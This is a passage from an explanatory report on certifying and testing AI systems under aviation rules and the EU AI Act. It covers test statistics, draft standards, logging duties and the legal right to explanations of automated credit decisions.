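Level 2 has two grades. In cooperation, the system supports the user's own goal by carrying out tasks that people assigned to it in advance. In collaboration, the user and the system work towards a shared goal and can reallocate tasks as the situation changes.

These numbers grade how much the system does without a person, whereas the letters in DO-178C grade the harm a failure could do. A Level 1 advisory system could still need a high assurance level if pilots have no other way to notice that its advice is wrong. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for a workable role with training, alerts, override and recovery.

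### The rules at the end of 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, but does not yet apply them to particular fields such as aircraft design or air traffic control. A second proposal is to do that, and EASA planned it for 2026, according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that by 10 September EASA had neither responded to them nor published the second proposal.

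EASA's technical thinking is ahead of its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI, and took comments until 12 August. The draft opens the way to operations in which the human user is remote or absent, but it is guidance for exploration and does not give manufacturers permission.

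Since 2019, a committee has been working on a joint standard meant as the equivalent of DO-178C for trained models. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and the American engineering body SAE calls it ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides shown to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report for 2025, published that month, lists the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The first issue is to cover only models that are trained on labelled examples, do not learn in service and sit at level C or below. The committee hasn't agreed on anything for levels A and B. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for a report on the gaps concerning reinforcement learning.

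The FAA has no general specifications like EASA's and prefers to agree on the evidence case by case with companies that bring it a real product. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Its 2024 roadmap nevertheless calls for applicants to stay within the existing certification process wherever they can. The two positions are compatible because the process can stay the same while the evidence submitted under it changes. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, whose parameters are frozen, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and starts with learned systems.

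The FAA has doubts about the joint standard because it focuses on how developers build a model, and the agency would rather judge the finished model. It has described six characteristics for applicants to turn into requirements: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. The objection is sensible because a careful process can still produce a bad network, and the DO-178C process was persuasive partly because inspectors could also read the resulting code. But testing the finished model runs into the sampling problem again, so an authority probably needs to assess both the process and the model.

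Another approach is to rely less on the network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American project that ran from 2021 to 2024, examined run-time assurance. In this approach, a monitor checks a component during flight and switches to a safer fallback if the component behaves incorrectly. If the monitor is written code, its developers can certify it under DO-178C. The report still concludes that AI needs new standards and certification processes of its own.

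### A neural network that recommends cruise altitudes

Collins Aerospace has taken a small neural network through the FAA's certification process. The network runs the company's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, and replaces a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose this function as a low-risk trial. It is at level D because a poor suggestion wastes some fuel and the pilot can ignore it.

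Collins sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results on accuracy and reliability. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several FAA equipment standards. The network had to meet the normal requirements even though it was only one part of a larger program. A Collins representative told Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* that assurance doesn't need to be reinvented, because engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technique it uses.

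Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the case as a demonstration that existing processes can certify machine learning, but it supports that claim less than it seems to. They publish no error rate, test-set size or sensitivity figure for the network, and do not say which questions the FAA left open. An issue paper also approves only a method of showing compliance, and the equipment must still be approved for flight.

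The choice of level matters even more, because at level D DO-178C does not require structural coverage or line-by-line tracing of code, even for conventional software. The two steps that do not work for neural networks were therefore not needed, and the FAA did not have to decide what could replace them. The network was also unusually easy to check. A conventional algorithm already computed the answer, so Collins could presumably compare the network against it at as many points as it liked. A runway detector has no such reference, so people have to label its test images one at a time.

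## Proving accuracy and robustness by testing

For most high-risk systems under the AI Act, as for the runway detector, no trusted algorithm already computes the right answers. A company that builds software to sort CVs therefore has to collect labelled examples, count the software's mistakes on them, and estimate how often it will go wrong in use. Articles 9, 10 and 15 govern this work, but they leave the most important number, the acceptable error rate, to the provider. There is also a statistical limit to how low an error rate any test can demonstrate.

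### What the three articles ask for

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must first address these risks by changing the design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for risks that design cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment.

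The main rule on testing is Article 9(8), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in a marked-up copy of the Act. Before release, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A metric is something to measure, such as the share of suitable applicants that a CV sorter wrongly rejects. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but the term most naturally means a limit on how often an error may occur. A CV sorter can pass with known errors, whereas a tester would accept the 40% debt rule only if every answer was right. Setting the threshold in advance stops the provider from choosing one to fit the results.

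Article 10 requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system, and have suitable statistical properties for the groups it will affect. The provider has to look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

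Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Accuracy is how often the output is right, and robustness is whether it stays right when something goes wrong, such as a badly scanned CV or a missing field. A provider could test robustness by running 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the layout the second time, and counting how many results change. The article lists backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, and has a separate rule on feedback loops in systems that keep learning.

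### Who sets the pass mark

None of these articles sets a numerical requirement. The provider chooses the metric, the threshold and the test size, and for most Annex III uses it also decides whether the system has passed. For a product such as a medical device, an outside assessor may review those choices. After the sale, a national market surveillance authority can challenge them, and a court may make the final decision.

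The choice of metric matters as much as the threshold. If 5% of borrowers default, a program that approves everyone is right 95% of the time but useless, because it doesn't identify any of the defaulters. A lender needs to know separately how many good borrowers the model refuses and how many bad ones it accepts, and has to decide how many errors of one kind it would tolerate to avoid one of the other.

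The test threshold also has to be stricter than the promised error rate, to allow for chance. Suppose the provider of a CV sorter promises an error rate of at most 5%, shown with 95% confidence on 500 test cases. Twenty-five errors would be exactly 5%, but a system with a true error rate somewhat above 5% could easily make only 25 errors by luck. To meet the promise, the sorter can make at most 16 errors, or 3.2%. A sorter with a true error rate of 4%, which is within the promised limit, would therefore fail the test almost four times in five. A larger test would reduce that problem but require more labelled CVs.

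Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. A buyer can then compare two products if both providers chose the same metric. Under Article 15(2), the European Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it has no duty to set limits.

### What a test without failures can show

The best possible test result is no failures at all. Suppose a system fails on an unknown share *p* of the cases it will meet, and a tester draws *n* of those cases independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only one time in twenty:

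(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, or about one case in 333. A bank that handles 100,000 applications a year could then expect up to 300 failures from a system that had none in testing. The general formula in the aviation section would give a bound of 3.9% here, because it does not make use of the absence of failures. One failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

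The same formula shows how much testing a given target requires:

| Target, at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 cases | 300 cases |
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The rate in the last row is roughly the one aviation allows for catastrophic failures. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, so 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need more than three centuries to log them. Testing alone can't show a rate this low for hand-written code either, which is why aviation authorities also rely on traceability.

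*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way, which is likely if the cars are only slightly safer than people, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Strictly, the cars would also have to use the same version of the software for all those miles.

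These figures are less discouraging for ordinary high-risk systems. Few people would demand a failure rate of one in a billion from a CV sorter, and a provider can collect 3,000 test cases. The provider's problem is more often that the cases do not meet the formula's assumptions.

### When the test cases mislead

The formula assumes independent cases. A provider might test an X-ray reader on 10,000 images from 200 patients, fifty each. With no failures, 3/*n* gives a bound of 0.03%. But images of the same chest resemble each other, so a model that reads one correctly will probably read the other forty-nine correctly too. If the model gets each patient's images either all right or all wrong, the test amounts to only 200 independent trials, and the bound is 1.5%.

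Testing many versions on the same cases causes a similar error. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, and keeps one that makes no mistakes in 1,000 cases. Each version has a 5% chance of doing this. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 64%, though none is better than the others. Setting the threshold in advance does not prevent this, since the developer can keep trying versions until one meets it. The AI Act's definitions help because they separate validation data, used to tune a model, from test data, used for "independent evaluation" of the result.

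A good average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. Take a CV sorter with these test results:

| Applicants | Test cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic qualifications | 9,500 | 9,215 | 97% |
| Foreign qualifications | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,565 | 95.7% |

The sorter passes a 95% accuracy threshold but is wrong about three in ten applicants with foreign qualifications. The provider should notice this, because Article 10 requires it to examine the data for bias. Article 13 also requires the instructions to give performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate", and no article sets a maximum gap between groups. Errors are harder to measure in smaller groups. The test set might include only ten women over fifty with foreign qualifications, and even if the sorter were right about all ten, its error rate for such applicants could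 be as high as 26%.

The same table shows how distribution shift can lower accuracy. If an employer buys the sorter and 40% of its applicants have foreign qualifications, overall accuracy falls to 86.2%, although the model and its accuracy for each group have not changed. A provider that knows the new mix of applicants can calculate this fall in advance from the group results, which is a good reason to record them. It cannot do so for a shift that changes the right answers, such as a rise in interest rates that makes once-safe borrowers default.

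Attackers break the assumptions because they don't choose inputs at random. An applicant who discovers that white text on a white background raises a CV's score can use that trick every time, so a 0.1% failure rate on random CVs is almost no guide to the rate under attack. Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, against several such techniques, including data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. Testers usually look for these weaknesses by attacking the system themselves. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a random test without failures, because a cleverer attacker may succeed later.

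### After a failed test

Suppose a tester finds that the program with the 40% debt rule refuses an applicant whose ratio is exactly 40%. The programmer finds "at least 40%" in the code where the credit officer wrote "above 40%", and corrects it. Anyone who reads the new line can confirm that the change affects only applicants at exactly 40%, so the earlier results for all other applicants remain valid. In a larger program the correction might have side effects, but the programmer can usually work out which parts of the code depend on the changed line.

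The developer cannot fix the CV sorter's 150 errors on foreign qualifications by correcting one faulty line, so it adds 2,000 CVs from abroad to the training data and retrains the model. On the same test, accuracy rises from 70% to 88% for foreign qualifications and falls from 97% to 96% for domestic ones. The model gives 90 more correct answers in the smaller group but 95 fewer in the larger one, so overall accuracy falls from 95.65% to 95.6%. A provider that had chosen overall accuracy as its only metric would have to conclude that the repair made the system worse. The developer also needs new test cases, because it used the old ones to decide what to fix.

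Developers can limit such damage by comparing the old and new versions case by case and rejecting an update that makes too many correct answers wrong. They can also leave the model unchanged and add a written rule that sends every CV with foreign qualifications to a recruiter. This reduces automation, but its effect is predictable, and it counts as a control measure under Article 9.

### What the draft standards add

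CEN and CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), explains how a provider should meet the requirements of Article 9. The version sent out for comment in May adapts established product safety methods. The provider sets criteria for acceptable risk, analyses what could go wrong, tests, applies controls, and then evaluates the remaining risks individually and together. The provider keeps the evidence in a risk management file, a term the draft takes from the medical device standard ISO 14971.

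For the CV sorter, the hazard might be that it performs poorly on foreign qualifications, and the harm might be that a qualified nurse never gets an interview. Before testing, the provider could decide that the sorter may wrongly reject at most 8% of suitable applicants in any group that makes up at least 5% of the total. It would then write a test plan and run the tests. If the sorter failed for one group, the provider would retrain it or send that group's CVs to a recruiter, then test again.

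The provider would choose the 8% figure itself. The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It also holds the provider to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which it defines as accepted good practice rather than the latest experimental research. A provider that chose a much looser limit than its competitors would therefore have to justify it. This method is harder to apply to rights than to injuries. Engineers have long argued about how many injuries per million uses a machine may cause, but an acceptable rate of discrimination is a strange idea in law, and the draft covers fundamental rights in a separate annex.

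The drafts on accuracy and robustness are further behind. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described a single draft on both subjects, prEN 18229-2, that was about to go to the Commission. By July, the official list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) gave that number to a draft on transparency and had no entry for accuracy or robustness in the series. The project page for Part 4 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, shows that accuracy became a separate project on 4 August. DIN gives the same date for Part 5, on robustness. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC were supposed to have adopted all the requested standards by August 2026.

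The accuracy draft is unlikely to supply a pass mark. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* promises terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, and a sector-neutral text can hardly say how accurate a credit scorer should be. Other drafts deal with parts of the problem:

- prEN 18284 defines ways to measure whether a data set is representative, relevant, complete and correct.
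- prEN 18283 covers bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, whether it comes from the data or from the design of the algorithm.
- prEN 18281 covers methods of evaluating computer vision systems.
- prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) records that it went out for comment on 7 May.

A provider that needs a method now can also use international standards, such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. These standards offer respectable measurement methods, but following them does not give the provider a presumption of conformity.

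### Independent validation in banking

Banks had to answer similar questions long before the AI Act. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. This definition covered both fitted regressions and boosted-tree scorers, so lenders had no reason to argue about whether regression was AI.

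The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are competent, have no stake in the model's approval and have enough influence to get it changed. Validators were therefore supposed to be independent of those who built or used the model. They examined whether the model's design and assumptions made sense, checked that it kept working as intended, and compared its forecasts with what happened.

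Suppose the loan model predicted that 4% of 12,000 new borrowers, or 480 people, would default within a year, and 660 did. If defaults were independent, chance would seldom move the total by more than about 45, so the validator can conclude that the model is underestimating risk. But defaults are not independent in a recession, so the validator also has to ask whether the model was badly built or the economy changed. Either answer might justify a higher safety margin until the bank has refitted the model.

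SR 11-7 set no numerical pass mark either. It relied on a second group of experts inside the bank, and supervisors checked that they did their job. The AI Act requires no such separation for credit scoring, so the provider's own staff can build the system, choose the threshold and carry out the conformity assessment. The older guidance seems stronger in this respect. It was weaker in another because it was mainly about harm to the bank, such as financial loss and reputational damage, and a model that wrongly refuses a small group of good borrowers may cost the bank very little.

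The European Commission has rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on management systems for organisations that use AI, partly because of this difference. In its reply to the European Ombudsman's inquiry into standard-setting, the Commission explained that the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the AI Act, and that following it would not satisfy Article 17 of the Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also notes that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations, while the Act protects individuals.

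### Is "appropriate" too vague?

The objection to Article 15 is that the provider of the CV sorter can't know before release whether 95.7% is an appropriate level of accuracy, and an authority that thinks it is not would have no agreed figure to cite. The European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards is stricter than Article 15. It says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

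The JRC replies that it may be impossible to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants standards to set general requirements under which each provider must show why its own choices are suitable. This is a reasonable argument against a single legal threshold, since an error rate that is tolerable in sorting CVs could be deadly in ranking emergency calls. But it is less convincing as a reason to leave everything to the provider, because a standard could require a minimum number of test cases, a stated confidence level and separate results for each large group without fixing any error rate. A standard could also set limits for specific uses such as credit scoring, where many firms do nearly the same thing.

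### Who writes the standards

As standards decide more, it matters more who drafts them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, brought the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting committee, JTC 21, and asked for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings to be made public. It based its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction*, the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* it found an overriding public interest in free access to them.

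The European Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgments do not cover drafts or minutes. It said industry has to be involved because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. Seven of its officials observe the committee but do not draft anything. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited, and anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

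On the committee's make-up, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" accounted for more than half of the experts. The survey is weak evidence. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants replied, and warns that they may not be representative. The "independents" could also include consultants, and the complainant wants to know who consultants' clients are. The Commission also said that it has no official statistics on the interests represented and cannot see the experts' professional affiliations, so it is poorly placed to rebut the charge.

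Small firms and trade unions do have formal roles in drafting the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that drafts prEN 18228, and the trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness. But taking part requires time and money. In slides for a January meeting of standards officials, ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. National bodies cast the votes, and the unions do not have enough experts to send one to each of the 34 bodies. ETUC also said that the unions' right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". According to the Commission, EU grants cover most of the costs of organisations like these, though the unions' share averages €366,000 a year for standards on every subject, not just AI.

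ETUC reports that the national bodies rejected the draft on quality management, which later became EN 18286, in its first vote in January 2026, and that the draft drew 1,288 comments. Its drafters then had to revise it. This may show that the process can correct itself, and it is also part of the reason the process is slow. In October the Commission proposed changes to the whole system that would speed it up and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

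As a public alternative, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

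## Documentation, logs and explanations

A provider that has tested its loan model knows roughly how often the model is wrong. The supervising authority, the bank that buys the model and a rejected applicant only know this if someone tells them. The AI Act entitles each of them to different information, and the GDPR entitles the applicant to some more.

| Who receives it | What they get | Who supplies it | Legal basis |
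|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities and notified bodies | Technical documentation and logs | Provider | AI Act, Articles 11 and 12 |
| Deployers | Instructions for use | Provider | AI Act, Article 13 |
| Affected people | An explanation of the decision | Deployer | AI Act, Article 86 |
| Affected people | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Controller, who decides why and how to process the data | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |

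### Files and logs for the authorities

The provider has to complete the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Under Article 11, in the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke, the file must demonstrate that the system complies and give authorities enough information to check. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the intended purpose, the version and a general description of the system
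- its logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them
- the origin of the training data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the metrics, test procedures and signed test reports
- the risk management system, the human oversight measures and the plan for monitoring after release.

A file like this could fit on a page for the 40% rule, because an inspector could answer most questions by reading the rule itself. The loan model's file would be much longer. It could record that analysts chose forty inputs and that the data on 50,000 past loans excludes applicants the lender had turned away, but an inspector still could not find the reason for a particular refusal in it.

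Providers must keep the file for ten years after release. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

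The loan model's provider has to work out for itself what each log entry should contain. A useful entry would contain the time, all forty inputs, the score of 9.3%, the 8% cut-off, any change an employee made and the exact version of the model. Without the version, nobody could reproduce the score after the next refit. The debt and the income would be enough to reproduce a result under the 40% rule, as long as the rule had stayed the same.

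Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the intended purpose, and for at least six months. Six months seems too short for credit, because a borrower may take a year to default. A bank that had deleted its logs by then could not use them to compare the model's forecasts with the outcomes.

CEN and CENELEC sent out a draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, for comment in May 2026. It defines an event, sets requirements for choosing which events to log, and has the provider reassess that choice continually. It also covers storage, retention, privacy and the protection of the logs themselves. It groups events by their use:

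- analysing hazardous situations
- detecting possible substantial modifications
- monitoring the system after release
- helping the deployer to monitor its operation.

For the loan model, the first group could include applications with incomes far outside the training data, and the second could include a sudden jump in refusals after an update. The draft isn't specific to any sector, and it builds on the risk management draft, prEN 18228, so much will depend on how well the provider has analysed its own risks.

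### Instructions for the deployer

A bank that buys the loan model will probably never see the technical file, so Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any known circumstances that could change those levels. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. They must set out the changes the provider has planned, the oversight measures, and the system's expected lifetime and maintenance needs. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and read the logs.

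The loan model's vendor might give a bank three warnings that the bank could act on: the vendor tested the model only on personal loans, the model underestimates risk for the self-employed, and its accuracy will probably fall if interest rates rise sharply.

The instructions are less certain to help the bank explain a refusal. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, but the provider only has to describe the system's ability to supply information that explains an output "where applicable". Article 86 requires the bank, not the provider, to give the applicant an explanation. A bank should therefore settle in the purchase contract what the provider will supply.

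### What an affected person can ask for

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask for clear and meaningful explanations of a decision that a deployer based on the output of a high-risk system. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The system must be listed in Annex III and not be one for critical infrastructure, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if an employee made the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

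Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR mainly covers the fully automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading judgment on Article 15(1)(h) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this explanation insufficient. The City of Vienna, which had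 to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had already complied, although it had provided no new information.

CK challenged the city's decision, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert. In the expert's view, the company had to disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the company also had to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She needed to check it because there were signs that it was untrue. The score the company had sent her indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

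The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose is to let them express their point of view and contest the automated decision, so they must be able to understand which of their data the system used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, adds that they must understand how the system used that data.

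Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result, but left the Vienna court to decide.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Protecting secrets must not lead to a refusal of all information. An Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

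The judgment gives CK a better explanation but no sure way to check that it is true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to verify it, and the expert had designed the list of scores for that purpose, but the CJEU did not require the company to hand over that list. An authority or court that can demand the formula can catch a plausible but false explanation much more easily than she can.

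### Two explanations of one refusal

A lender using the 40% rule can explain a refusal by stating the rule and the applicant's figure: "We refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of yearly income, and yours come to 41.7%." This letter describes exactly what the program did, and it tells the applicant which data counted, how they counted, and that paying off €500 would be enough.

For the loan model, the lender has to calculate an explanation separately. One common kind is a feature attribution, which divides a score among the applicant's characteristics. The widely used method SHAP does this with Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result. In a simple version, the lender starts from an approved applicant with a 5% risk of default. It replaces that person's data with the refused applicant's data one item at a time, notes how much the score changes at each step,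 and averages the changes over every possible order. The result might be:

| Characteristic | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Debt ratio of 41.7% | +2.1 |
| Moved house last year | +1.4 |
| Four years in current job | +0.9 |
| Savings | −0.4 |
| Everything else | +0.3 |
| Total, from 5.0% to 9.3% | +4.3 |

The other common kind is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar applicant whom the model would approve. The lender might write: "With a debt of €9,500 instead of €12,500, your risk score would have been 7.9%, and we would have approved the loan." This comes close to what the CJEU suggested. It is easier to act on than the table, but it doesn't mention the house move. A different counterfactual might leave the debt unchanged and require two more years in the job.

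### How two valid methods disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes an applicant with four problems that raise a risk score, measured on a logarithmic scale. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

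The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally between the short history and heavy credit use. Whichever comes first in the order adds nothing and the other adds all 4, so each averages 2 over the two orders. Another method calculates how far the score would fall if the applicant corrected one problem and left the rest alone.

| Problem | Shapley share | Fall if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
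| Heavy credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name late payments and inquiries under the first method, and short history and heavy credit use under the second. Both calculations are correct. If the credit use figure in the file were wrong, only a letter based on the second method would prompt the applicant to check it. But the second method fails when an applicant has two problems and either one is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes the penalty to neither.

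The main reason identified for a refusal can also depend on which applicants are used for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the late payments were the main reason for the refusal. When they kept the same model but compared the same applicant with people who had passed despite similar payment problems, and who used 27% of their credit on average, credit use became the main reason.

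Changing the model can change the reasons for a decision even when the decision stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) reports that, across 24 data sets, pairs of models that made identical predictions ranked the inputs very differently in 35.4% of cases. Both explanations can be true, since two models can reach the same result in different ways. When a lender tells an applicant that debt was the main reason for a refusal, that explanation describes the lender's model, and an equally accurate model might have refused the same person mainly for something else.

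### How faithful the explanations are

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved on the input being explained. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured the faithfulness of SHAP and of LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. The study used a rank correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement and random explanations score about 0. SHAP averaged 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian housing data, but they averaged only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality data.

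The explanations were therefore informative, but on the wine data they often ranked the inputs wrongly. Neither data set concerns credit, so these figures can't be used to estimate how accurate explanations of loan models would be. Because the results differed so much between the two data sets, a lender has good reason to test explanations on its own model.

There are several valid tests, just as there are several valid explanations, and they can disagree. One test removes the characteristics that the explanation names and checks whether the score changes. Another keeps only those characteristics and checks whether the score stays the same. When both problems that can trigger the penalty are present, an explanation that names only one fails the first test, because the other problem keeps the penalty in place. The same explanation passes the second test, because the named problem is enough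 to trigger the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation should tell its reader.

A lender that asks a language model to turn the numbers behind a decision into a letter adds another source of error. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this on several data sets, including German credit records. In 86% of the cases where a letter got the direction of an effect wrong, it presented a favourable characteristic as a reason for the bad decision. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support the decision, the language models invented a reason. More expensive models did better. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, named the applicant's checking account as the main factor whether or not it was. As a result, it identified the main factor correctly for 65% of women, compared with 90% of men.

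### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever method they use to decide. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant of the right to receive them. Under Regulation B, saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

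The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must come from what the employee reviewed if an employee made the decision, or from the factors scored if a scoring system made it. The lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear, but doesn't have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant. A reason as brief as "length of residence" is enough. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

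This is less than the CJEU requires. Under the 40% rule, a US notice could consist of the words "debt compared with income", with no mention of the 40% limit.

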